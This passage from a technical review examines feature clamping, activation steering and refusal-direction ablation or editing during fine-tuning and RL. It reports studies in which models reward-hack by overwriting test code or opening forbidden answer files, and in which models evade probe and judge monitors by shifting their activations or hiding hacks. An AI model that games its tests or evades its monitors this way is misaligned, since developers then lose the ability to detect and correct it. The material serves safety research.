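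The scoring may also be faulty. Answers that admitted ignorance were meant to get full marks, but the code in the paper's appendix joins 14 refusal phrases into one long pattern, which an answer matches only if it contains all of them in order. If the experiment used this code, honest refusals got no special credit, and the scores mostly measured closeness to the expected trivia answers.

A modern version of the experiment would extract one vector before training and use it at every starting point. It would also have to separate timing from duration. If every clamp continues to the end of the run, the early clamps also last longest. If every clamp lasts the same number of steps, a decaying learning rate reduces the effect of the later ones. Running each schedule at both a constant and a decaying learning rate would help separate these effects.

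### Switching the intervention on and off

An intermittent schedule turns the intervention on for only some training steps, either in a regular pattern or at random. Suppose it is on for a share $p$ of the steps, spread evenly through the run. The worked model then gives

$$w_{\mathrm{steer}} = (1 - ps)\left(1 - e^{-T}\right), \qquad w_{\mathrm{clamp}} = 1 - e^{-(1-p)T}$$

With $p = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and $T = 3$, steering leaves $w$ at 0.475 and a gradient-blocking clamp leaves it at 0.777. The difference grows in a longer run. Steering holds the weight near 0.5 because the steered steps keep reversing the increases from the unsteered steps. The gradient-blocking clamp eventually fails, even if it is on for 90 per cent of the steps, because the unclamped steps keep raising the weight towards 1 and nothing lowers it.

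The result for steering is probably too optimistic, because a real model may be able to detect whether the vector is present. If the worked model has a second weight that acts only when steering is on, it can learn the full trait for unsteered steps and use the second weight to cancel the vector on steered ones. With steering on half the time, $w$ ends at 0.587 instead of 0.475, and in a longer run it approaches 1. Intermittent steering could therefore teach a model to show the trait whenever the vector is absent, as it will be when people use the model.

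The experiments with inoculation prompts also suggest that consistency matters. Drawing at random from several prompts protected models much less than repeating a single one, even though every training example had a prompt asking for the trait and only the wording varied. Skipping the intervention on some steps would be a larger inconsistency, although a vector may not behave like a prompt in this respect.

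A developer could avoid the conflict by choosing which examples to clamp on instead of which steps. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) applies this approach to prompts, with the aim of preserving wanted traits and narrowing the range of prompts that bring the unwanted trait back. It adds a fixed inoculation prompt to examples that show both the wanted and unwanted traits. Clean examples get other prompts, divided about equally among neutral instructions, unrelated statements and two kinds of negation of the inoculation prompt. The method repeats the clean examples before assigning their prompts, so the same example can appear with different prompts.

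A matching schedule for steering would turn the vector on only for examples that show the trait. In the worked model, the target level would be 1 for steered examples and 0 for unsteered ones. With a steering strength of 1, a weight of 0 fits both, so training would not change it. But the developer would need to know which examples show the trait, and the model would learn the trait from any they missed, because the vector would be off for those examples. A conditional clamp does something similar for individual tokens, using the SAE to detect the trait.

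#### Random ablation can strengthen a behaviour

Intermittent ablation has a different effect when the training answers contain the behaviour that the ablation suppresses. Refusal-feature adversarial training uses this effect to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Many attacks work by suppressing the direction that a model uses for refusal. During fine-tuning, the method ablates this direction on a random share of harmful requests but keeps a refusal as the target answer, so the model has to learn to refuse both with and without the direction. A later method, DeepRefusal, also ablates the direction at random during fine-tuning, across layers and token positions.

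In the two-weight model, let $u$ now be refusal along the known direction and $v$ refusal by other means. An ablation removes $u$ from the output on a random half of the steps, so only $v$ can reduce the error on those steps.

| During training | Final $u$ | Final $v$ | Refusal with $u$ intact | Refusal if an attacker removes $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.998 | 0.499 |
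| Random ablation on half the steps | 0.243 | 0.830 | 1.073 | 0.830 |

The random ablation moves much of the behaviour to the other weight, $v$, where removing the known direction no longer affects it. Total refusal also rises slightly above the level that fits the data, because $v$ has grown to compensate for the steps on which $u$ was missing.

Intermittent clamping is useful for refusal but would be harmful for flattery. If a developer intermittently clamps a flattery feature at zero while training on flattering answers, training pushes the model to learn flattery along other directions, while the unclamped steps let it keep using the original one. Both would contribute after the clamp is released. The flattery would also be harder to remove, because clamping the original feature in the finished model would leave most of it in place. Ablating the feature throughout training also pushes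 the model to use other directions, but it blocks learning along the original one. Intermittent ablation is safer when the data also fit a rule that doesn't need the concept, as in the gender-bias task, because the other weight can then learn the wanted rule.

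## How long to clamp, and what remains after release

A developer planning a clamp must choose how many steps it lasts, how strong it is, and how much training follows its release. Duration and strength can't be treated as a single dose in either additive steering or clamping, so doubling the strength doesn't necessarily make up for halving the duration.

### Why strength times duration is a poor measure

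With additive steering, the strength sets the level at which the weights settle, and the duration determines how close they get to it. The table shows the difference in the one-weight worked model, using three schedules for a run of length 3. In each schedule, strength times duration equals 3.

| Strength | When steering is on | Final trait level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Throughout | 0 |
| 3 | First third | 0.694 |
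| 3 | Last third | −0.946 |

Strong steering at the start leaves most of the trait in place, because the model can still learn it during the remaining two-thirds of the run. The same steering at the end pushes the trait well below its original level. When the clamp blocks the gradient, its strength makes no difference, and clamping for a third of the run leaves the trait at 0.865 at a strength of either 1 or 3.

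Real runs also suggest that extra training steps can't make up for low strength. In *Shifting the Gradient*, a run at strength 2 ended with an evil score of 33.3, compared with 2.8 at strength 9 over the same number of steps. The score at strength 2 levelled off early, so a longer run would probably not have closed the gap. Farrell and colleagues found that the clamp value also mattered in finished models, where negative clamps removed knowledge but a clamp at zero did not.

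### Too strong, or too long

The clearest evidence of excess comes from the experiments that forced the training signal to point away from evil. Let $u$ be the signal at one token, $v$ the evil vector scaled to length 1, and $s = u \cdot v$. The code replaced $u$ with

$$\tilde u = u - s\,v - |s|\,v$$

The intervention left the signal unchanged if it already pointed away from evil. Otherwise, it reversed the signal's component along $v$ and kept that component's size. After one pass through the data, the model's coherence score was 81.8, compared with 89.4 for a model trained with unaltered gradients. When the team continued beyond one pass, the activations moved far along the vector and the text became incoherent. The same happened when the team forced the signal towards evil for more than one pass.

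A likely reason is that forcing removes a correction that ordinary training provides. When the weights overshoot, the error changes sign, and the gradient pushes them back. If the one-weight model always pushes downwards with a force equal to the size of its error, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -|w - 1|, \qquad w = 1 - e^{t}$$

The weight reaches −1.7 at $t = 1$ and −19 at $t = 3$, because each update increases the error, which makes the next update larger. A language model's gradients would not grow this regularly, but they lose the same correction.

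Steering at a very high strength also destroys coherence. The gradient can still change sign, but the weights have to move a long way to offset the vector, and nothing balances that movement once the vector is removed. *Shifting the Gradient* gives a typical answer from each kind of collapsed model. After three passes with a forced signal, the answer was a string of common words, including "their to to them is them to what". After steering at strength 100, it was mostly programming terms such as "setBackgroundColor". The judge model gave both answers 0 for coherence and 0 for evil, so a developer who measured only the trait would have counted both as complete successes.

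The main experiments used strengths well below this point. When the evil answers were in capitals, coherence was 80.3 without steering, 78.7 at strength 1.5 and 89.3 at strength 9, so this model's breaking point seems to lie between 9 and 100. However, the model learned little of the harmless capitalisation even at strength 3. Steering can therefore be too strong well before the text becomes incoherent.

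An upward clamp could cause a similar displacement on tokens where the feature is inactive. A long clamp is also risky at any strength because the feature may drift and the model may find another way to express the trait, as it did in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs.

### How the length of training changes protection

*Shifting the Gradient* examined training length in more detail for inoculation prompts than for steering. The team trained models on evil answers written in capitals and tested them after each of three passes. The table gives each score as a percentage of the undefended model's score after the same pass.

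| Prompt during training | Evil, one pass | Evil, three passes | Capitals, one pass | Capitals, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evil prompt | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One capitals prompt | 10 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Three capitals prompts | 59 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| First sycophancy prompt | 6 | 55 | 3 | 53 |
| Second sycophancy prompt | 73 | 92 | 20 | 74 |
| Three neutral prompts | 95 | 97 | 92 | 101 |

The evil and capitals prompts kept suppressing the behaviour they described, but in some cases their effect on the other behaviour faded. The sycophancy prompts lost much of their effect on both evil and capitals. The first sycophancy prompt appeared to block nearly all of the evil trait after one pass, but by the third it blocked less than half.

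The first-pass results come from the middle of a three-pass learning-rate schedule, so they don't show what a complete one-pass run would do. The amount of training in a pass also depends on the recipe. The team used another recipe with a single pass, a learning rate ten times as high and a smaller LoRA. Under that recipe, the first sycophancy prompt left 93 per cent of the evil score. Several other settings changed too, including the system prompt, so the learning rate may not explain the whole difference.

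The team did not publish a matching pass-by-pass comparison of evil and capitals under steering, and steering may follow a different pattern. A developer using a clamp would need to measure both the unwanted trait and some harmless learning at several checkpoints, with the clamp off each time.

### Testing at the end of training

If the clamp stays on until training ends, the main test is how the model behaves without it. An average score can hide a wide range of behaviour. The model steered at strength 2 had an average evil score of 33.3, but 30 per cent of its answers scored 50 or more. Inoculation prompting gave a similar average, with 36 per cent of answers scoring 50 or more.

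The team chose a question about handling conflicts between groups because its range of scores was especially wide. One answer from the steered model scored 0 and discussed ways to address inequality. Another scored 90 and recommended identifying and targeting the most vulnerable group first. A developer who read only one answer could easily have missed the problem. The share of seriously bad answers may matter more than the average. The test should also include the system prompt from training, since much of the remaining evil behaviour depended on it.

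### Releasing the clamp in mid-training

If training continues on the same data after release, the model can learn the trait again. The main experiments on preventative steering and CAFT don't measure this, because the intervention stayed on until the end of fine-tuning.

Relearning is a real risk, because the steered model's training signal, measured without the vector, pointed more towards evil at the end of the run than at the start. This comparison uses a cosine, which doesn't measure the size of the signal, so we can't infer from it how quickly the trait would return.

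In the one-weight model, stronger steering only delays the return. Long steering at strength 2 brings the weight to −1. After release, the weight takes 0.69 units of training to climb back to 0, then rises exactly as it would have without steering. If a developer wants to release a clamp early, it is safer to continue training on data that doesn't show the trait.

Experiments on emergent misalignment show how a relearning test can mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) made models misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, then trained them on aligned examples. A small number of these examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. After the paper equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, it could again move the models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

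If an experiment releases the clamp partway through training, and the data before and after release differ in length or format, the model may appear to keep or lose a trait for reasons that have little to do with the clamp. A control run should use the same two sets of data, in the same order, without a clamp.

### Steering written into the weights

The closest evidence on what survives further training comes from steering that researchers wrote directly into a model's weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. To suppress refusal, they edited every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

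$$W' = W - a\,d\,d^\top W$$

Here $d$ is the unit-length refusal direction and $a$ is the strength of the edit. With $a = 1$, the matrix's output no longer has any component along $d$. Using a plus sign and a direction for brevity also made models answer more briefly, by amplifying the matrices' existing output along that direction.

They then trained all the weights further in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ran for 1,024 steps on OpenOrca, a general set of instructions and answers. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 per cent of its answers are refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the model's own answers, ran for about 420 steps. The reward model gave harmful answers low scores. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

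| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

To measure what remained of the edit's effect, they used

$$P = \frac{R_{\mathrm{original}} - R_{\mathrm{trained}}}{R_{\mathrm{original}} - R_{\mathrm{edited}}}$$

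where $R$ is the refusal rate. A value of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that refusals have returned to their original level. On average, the edit lost 69 per cent of its effect in the SFT runs and 2 per cent in the RLHF runs. The brevity edit lost 27 per cent of its effect in the SFT runs, mostly because of Qwen and SOLAR, and none on average in the RLHF runs.

The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF is gentler than SFT. Glass and colleagues think the important factor is how strongly training opposes the steered behaviour. OpenOrca contains examples of refusal but little that specifically opposes brevity. Their explanation fits the average results, but they did not test it by varying the share of refusals.

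The edit still had some effect after SFT. Unedited models that went through the same SFT refused 94 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 61 per cent for the edited ones. The gap between them was 84 points before SFT and 33 points after. The edited SOLAR refused 17 points fewer requests after SFT than the unedited SOLAR, which refused 79 per cent, even though the edited model had returned to its original refusal rate.

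### How behaviour can return while the edit remains

Further training reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit to the weights in any of the 20 runs. Glass and colleagues also measured how strongly the matrices wrote along the steering direction. In the SFT runs on refusal, training restored only about 1 per cent of the strength the edit had removed, even though most of the behaviour came back. Across all runs, models that recovered more of the behaviour did not reliably recover more of the original weights.

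The behaviour can be restored without restoring the weights. The row $d^\top W$ determines which inputs make the matrix $W$ write along $d$, so reversing the edit would mean rebuilding that row. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions, but the change had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original row, so it rebuilt little of what the edit had removed.

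Refusal may now depend on other directions. The models had learned refusal long before the edit, so other weights may have retained much of what they needed to refuse. A few refusals in the training data could then strengthen an alternative route. Glass and colleagues favour this explanation, but they did not trace the route.

A small new pattern along $d$ may also produce much of the effect. Suppose the original row has 4,096 entries, each of size 1, so its length is 64. An input of length 1 at a typical random angle to the row makes it write about 1 unit along $d$. A new row with a length of only 0.64, or 1 per cent of the original, writes 0.64 units if it points directly along that input. The real refusal row probably matches harmful requests better than a random row would, so a new row this small would restore a smaller share of the original output. Still, the size of a weight change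 isn't enough to infer its effect on a particular kind of prompt.

Steering the fine-tuned model against $d$ again would help separate the two explanations. If its refusals disappeared, they would still depend on $d$. If they remained, the model would probably be producing them another way. Glass and colleagues expect the refusals to remain but did not run the test.

These experiments are only an analogy for releasing a clamp. They start with a deliberate edit to a finished model, whereas a released clamp leaves only the changes that training made while it was on. The edit also removed an existing behaviour, refusal, while preventative steering is meant to stop a model from acquiring a trait. Additive steering adds the same amount whatever the activations are, which this kind of matrix edit can't reproduce, so the study has no direct counterpart to it.

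The pressure to relearn a trait could also be much greater after a clamp. In the SFT runs, about one example in a thousand opposed the edit. If a developer releases a flattery clamp and keeps training on the same flattering answers, nearly every example may teach flattery. But fine-tuning often uses LoRA, which restricts weight changes more than the full training in this study. We can't predict from these results how quickly a trait would return, but they do show that checking the weights is not enough.

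### Narrow and general solutions

A clamp may work by making a model learn a narrow solution, such as giving bad financial advice without becoming malicious in other areas. Such solutions seem to exist, since CAFT and GRASP both produced models that could write insecure code with much less broad misalignment. It is still unclear whether a model would drift back to the general solution after release.

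In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule on one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that combined better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. They could also predict detailed alignment scores after fine-tuning from the original models' activations on the test prompts. The general solution therefore seems to depend partly on tendencies the model had before fine-tuning, which a temporary clamp wouldn't necessarily remove.

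These results make drift plausible but don't demonstrate it. The experiments varied how models learned from the start, and none began with a narrow solution and then lifted a constraint. A clamp could also still produce a narrow solution even though different schedules did not.

Whether drift happens may depend on how well the narrow solution fits the data at release. In the two-weight flattery example, an early clamp on the general habit kept that habit small even after release, because the narrow habit had already fitted most of the data. Ending the clamp sooner leaves more error for the general habit to reduce.

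Release can also create new errors, because the later layers have adapted to the clamped activations. As training corrects these errors, it may strengthen the general solution, even if the model fit the training data well before release. A developer could check for such errors by measuring the training loss with the clamp off just before release. If the loss is much higher than with the clamp on, the model still has a lot to learn without the clamp.

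Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, could cause drift even without any error, because it favours a smaller sum of squares. Splitting a total weight of 1 equally between a general weight and a narrow one gives a sum of 0.5, while putting it all on the narrow one gives 1. But with the settings in *Shifting the Gradient*, weight decay alone would shrink each trained weight by only about 0.002 per cent over three passes. In fine-tuning runs that short, the remaining error and the disturbance at release are more likely to matter.

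### Hidden or removed

A model can also retain knowledge that an ordinary test fails to detect. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied 23 public models that other developers had tried to make forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' scores on a standard multiple-choice test had fallen towards chance. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

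In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons also brought back lost answers, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that the group contained several dozen of about 460,000 neurons. The study shows that a model can score low on a test because something interferes with an answer it could still produce. It doesn't show that complete removal is impossible, and it did not test whether the models could help someone carry out an attack.

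A training-time clamp is meant to prevent new learning, so it may leave less hidden knowledge in a model than unlearning, which is meant to remove what the model already knows. But most language models can already flatter before fine-tuning, and a clamp could make flattery easier to trigger without changing their usual answers. A developer could check this by comparing the probabilities that the original model and the model after the clamp is released assign to flattering and neutral answers, or by measuring how much steering each model needs before it flatters.

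As a harder test, the developer could briefly fine-tune copies of the original and released models on the same few flattering answers, without a clamp, and compare how quickly each starts to flatter. Both would probably do so eventually, but if the released model learned much faster, the clamped training had probably taught it part of the trait.

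## Clamping during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates its own training data. It answers a set of prompts, a program or another model gives each answer a reward, and the optimiser makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Each training step therefore runs the model twice, first to sample the answers and then to compute the update. A clamp can be on during either run or both. Supervised fine-tuning has only the second run, because its answers come from a fixed dataset.

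### Sampling and updating

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Ordinary RL moves the weights along the policy gradient,

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that makes answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(y)$ is the answer's reward minus a baseline, often the average reward, so training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

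With a clamp, the model that samples may differ from the model in the update, even though both have the same weights. If $\mu$ is the first and $\nu$ the second, the update becomes

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \nu(y \mid x)\big]$$

Reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended, gives a simple example. Suppose a model can rewrite the tests that grade its code. It does so in 10 per cent of its answers and always earns a reward of 1. Its honest attempts earn 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. A clamp on a reward-hacking feature raises the share of hacks to 99 per cent. To keep the calculation short, let one weight set the log-odds of hacking, and let the clamp add a constant to them. If the model hacks at rate $s$ while sampling and at rate $u$ in the update, the average push on the weight is

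$$g = 0.8\, s(1-s) + (m - b)(s - u)$$

where $m$ is the average reward of the sampled answers and $b$ is the baseline. The first term comes from comparing hacks with honest attempts, which earn 0.8 less on average, so it is large only if the sample contains plenty of both. The second term makes the model copy whatever it sampled.

| Clamp on during | $s$ | $u$ | Push towards hacking, no baseline | Push towards hacking, average reward as baseline |
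|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run | 10% | 10% | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Sampling only | 99% | 10% | 0.891 | 0.008 |
| Both runs | 99% | 99% | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Update only | 10% | 99% | −0.177 | 0.072 |

Without a baseline, the same clamp can teach hacking or discourage it, depending on when it is on. Clamping only during sampling trains the unclamped model to reproduce the clamped answers. If the clamp is on only during the update, the clamped model gives hacking a much higher probability than its frequency in the sample, and training lowers the weight to correct this, much as in preventative steering.

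If the clamp is on in both runs, the model earns its reward with the clamp's help. Nearly every answer is a hack with the same reward, so the weight hardly moves, and once the clamp is off the model hacks about as often as it did at the start. But the model has few answers that aren't hacks to learn from, so it may not get better at coding. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this drawback, because the dataset supplies the good answers.

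The copying term disappears when the baseline is the average reward, and neither mismatched case has its special effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, uses such a baseline. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, a step the table omits. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* that a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes no gradient. In the example, 85 per cent of groups of 16 clamped answers would contain only hacks.

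The code may also correct for the mismatch by multiplying each answer's contribution by $\nu(y \mid x) / \mu(y \mid x)$. When the clamp is on only during sampling, honest answers get a weight of 90 and hacks get 0.1. The correction restores the ordinary push of 0.072 on average, so the clamp adds noise without changing the average update. When the clamp is on only in the update, hacks get a weight of 9.9 and honest answers get 0.011. GRPO clips ratios that are far from 1, so nearly all these answers would drop out of the update. A description of a clamp in RL therefore has to specify the baseline, this ratio, and the runs in which the clamp is on.

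### Learning from steered answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the sampling-only case with dense vectors. Their method, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, apply mainly to Qwen3-4B, samples each group of answers at several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3, and then updates the model without steering. The reward is

$$r = r_0 + \alpha\beta$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the task, $\beta$ is the steering strength and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Mixing strengths solves the baseline problem. Answers sampled at 0.3 earn more than those sampled at −0.3, so the unsteered model still learns to copy them after GRPO subtracts the average. However, the bonus depends on the strength and not on the answer, so a steered answer receives it even if it doesn't show the behaviour.

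One experiment used steering to make explanations more expert. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training with steering raised the expertise score from 26.3 to 64.3 and accuracy from 44.0 to 75.4 per cent. Rewarding expertise directly, without steering, produced an expertise score of 30.6 and accuracy of 63.5 per cent. A text version of the method, which included an instruction to write like an expert during sampling but left it out of the update, reached an expertise score of only 30.5.

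The method can also weaken an unwanted behaviour. When prompts contained misleading statements, the original model answered 23.6 per cent of questions correctly, and many groups of answers contained no correct one to reward. Steering the model towards independent reasoning produced some correct answers, and final accuracy was 64.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues warn that using very different steering strengths may produce answers too far from what the unsteered model would write. The method also depends on a vector that brings out useful answers, and a sparse feature used in its place would have to do the same.

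*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the closest result to a clamp that is on in both runs and then released. Its method, GRAFT, uses a removable adapter that learns the hacking during training. With the adapter attached, the model used trivial tests to hack in up to 38 per cent of its attempts. Without it, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the model still did better on the task than before training. The adapter learns the hacks as they appear, whereas a clamp applies a fixed change from the start, so a clamp might separate hacking from honest skill less well. Inoculation prompting is the equivalent method for text, and *Steering RL Training* includes it in a benchmark of defences against reward hacking during RL.

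### Hacking, retreat and rebound

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tracked reward hacking over 200 steps of GRPO. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, sampling 16 answers to each of 16 problems at every step. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for code that passed all the tests. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so.

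Both models went through three phases, and the pattern recurred with five random seeds for each.

| Phase | Approximate steps | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Failed hacking | 0–10 | Rewrote the tests, but with checks that their own code failed |
| Retreat | 10–25 | Mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| Rebound | 25–200 | Replaced the tests with print statements that always passed |

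The rebound seems to depend on how much reward the models can get by actually solving problems. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept finding solutions and showed no rebound, but Llama solved fewer and did show one. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, a lower limit made the rebound happen earlier.

They then looked for a direction that tracked the hacking. They computed the mean difference in activations between taking a shortcut and doing the job properly, using 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. Activations along this direction separated hacks from other answers with a score of 97, where 50 is chance, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 51 and 57. The direction barely changed during RL. When they extracted it again from the trained models, its cosine with the original was at least 0.99.

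Their main method, Advantage Modification, reads activations along the shortcut direction but doesn't steer them. It changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. If $z$ is an answer's shortcut score relative to the rest of its group, measured in standard deviations, the more effective version uses

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big) \quad \text{if } z > 0$$

and leaves other rewards alone. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Wu and Tang call this a discount, but $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 whenever $z$ is positive, so at their chosen setting of $\alpha = 2$ the reward changes sign. An answer with $z = 1$ and a reward of 3.5 ends up with −1.6, whether it is a hack or a correct solution with a high score. This may be why Phi's hack rate fell from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent between $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ and then levelled off. The paper also takes the score from the last token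 of the prompt, which would be the same for every answer in a group, so it presumably means the last token of the whole text.

One baseline, generation-time suppression, is closer to a clamp. It removes any positive component along the shortcut direction in the intermediate-to-late layers while the model samples answers. Wu and Tang don't say whether the suppression stays on during the update. Another baseline penalises answers that a judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, identifies as hacks. The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could overwrite the tests, and how many LeetCode problems they solved when they could not.

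| Training | Phi: hacks | Phi: solved | Llama: hacks | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
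| Advantage Modification, multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Changing the reward worked much better than suppressing the direction, but only in the multiplicative version. The judge came fairly close to that result without using activations. Even the best method left far more hacking than training without access to the tests.

Wu and Tang suggest that suppression fails because the weights can still route around the blocked direction. The worked example shows how suppression could fail even without a new route. If a downward clamp, on in both runs, cuts hacking from 10 to 1 per cent, the push on the weight shrinks from 0.072 to 0.008. It keeps the same direction because hacks still earn more than honest attempts. The clamped model therefore still reaches a hack rate of 50 per cent, though it takes about eight times as long as the unclamped model. If the developer then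 releases the clamp, the rate jumps to 92 per cent, because the weight has grown enough to offset the clamp.

Steering can also be applied after training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reduced hacking in Qwen3.5-27B, with little loss of ability, by capping activations along a hacking direction.

### Internal signals as rewards and penalties

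Goodfire, a company that develops tools for reading models' internal activity, has taken the reward-based approach further. It usually detects a concept with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* used probes as RL rewards to reduce hallucination. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper by Goodfire researchers Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), applied the idea to reward hacking and tested what happens to the probe.

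Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target. A file held the exact number, but the model was told not to open it. Ordinary GRPO raised the rate of peeking from about 15 to 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward of any answer whose highest activation along a hacking direction was above the group's average. Peeking almost vanished within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96 to 98 per cent. Applying the penalty to a random direction had no effect, and discarding the answers in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs.

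"Honest" has a limited meaning here, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the permitted way to earn full reward was to learn that quirk. But the effect carried over to chess puzzles, which had their own forbidden answer file. The model trained with ordinary GRPO on Countdown read that file 99 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the original model and at most 0.4 per cent for the penalised models.

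The penalty can enter training in two ways. If $z_\theta(y)$ is the probe's score for an answer, the gradient of its average is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[z_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta z_\theta(y)\big]$$

Descending along the first term makes high-scoring answers rarer, while descending along the second lowers the score of a given answer, which can happen without changing behaviour. An ordinary RL penalty has only the first term, because the code treats the score as a fixed number.

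Both versions stopped the peeking, but they affected the probe differently. With the second term included, the original probe's accuracy on a fixed set of answers fell from 98 to 57 per cent after 150 updates. Without it, accuracy was still 87 to 90 per cent. A newly fitted probe was 97 to 98 per cent accurate in every case. Fel and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained models to avoid harmful answers. Scoring answers with a frozen copy of the original model reduced harmful answers the most and largely preserved the original probe, but the trained models refused 14 to 20 per cent of safe requests.

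Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) got less encouraging results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on a similar LeetCode environment for 400 steps, with ten seeds, and penalised answers that a probe or a judge model flagged. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. When trained against the probe, the model first found hacks that the probe had always missed. Later, its activations shifted so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. This happened even though no gradient passed through the probe, so leaving out the second term does not guarantee a reliable signal. When the model was trained against the judge, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and these hacks were slightly more likely to pass.

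Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Fel and colleagues trained their Countdown probe on tool calls from the same task, while Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other domains. When Wong and colleagues instead used a probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs, it prevented hacking completely in repeats of those runs, but on new seeds the activations shifted away from it. Fel and colleagues also evaluated their probe on answers from the original model. This test shows whether the representation of known hacks has moved, but not whether the probe would catch a new kind of hack.

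A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right only 70 or 90 per cent of the time but made mistakes at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors with similar or higher accuracy, because the model could not learn which hacks would pass. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but the model also learned more evasion. Including easier problems reduced hacking, which fits Wu and Tang's finding that the rebound depends on honest reward.

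### Whether a signal survives training against it

These results bear on a general objection to using internal signals in training, which *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* summarises as a warning that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector fires, training favours any change that stops the detector from firing, and better behaviour is only one such change. The developer may then lose both the penalty and a way of noticing the problem. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

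A developer could respond by recalibrating the detector, as Fel and colleagues did. This is reassuring about the experiments so far, since the information was still in the activations. But fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour, which will be hard to collect if the model has learned a form of hacking nobody recognises. Booth also notes that Goodfire tested only models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

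*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives another reply. It argues that an intervention must be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on a task, but that if the task also has an acceptable solution, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn. The post cites CAFT as an example. The experiments with easier problems support this argument, because models hacked less when they could earn reward honestly.

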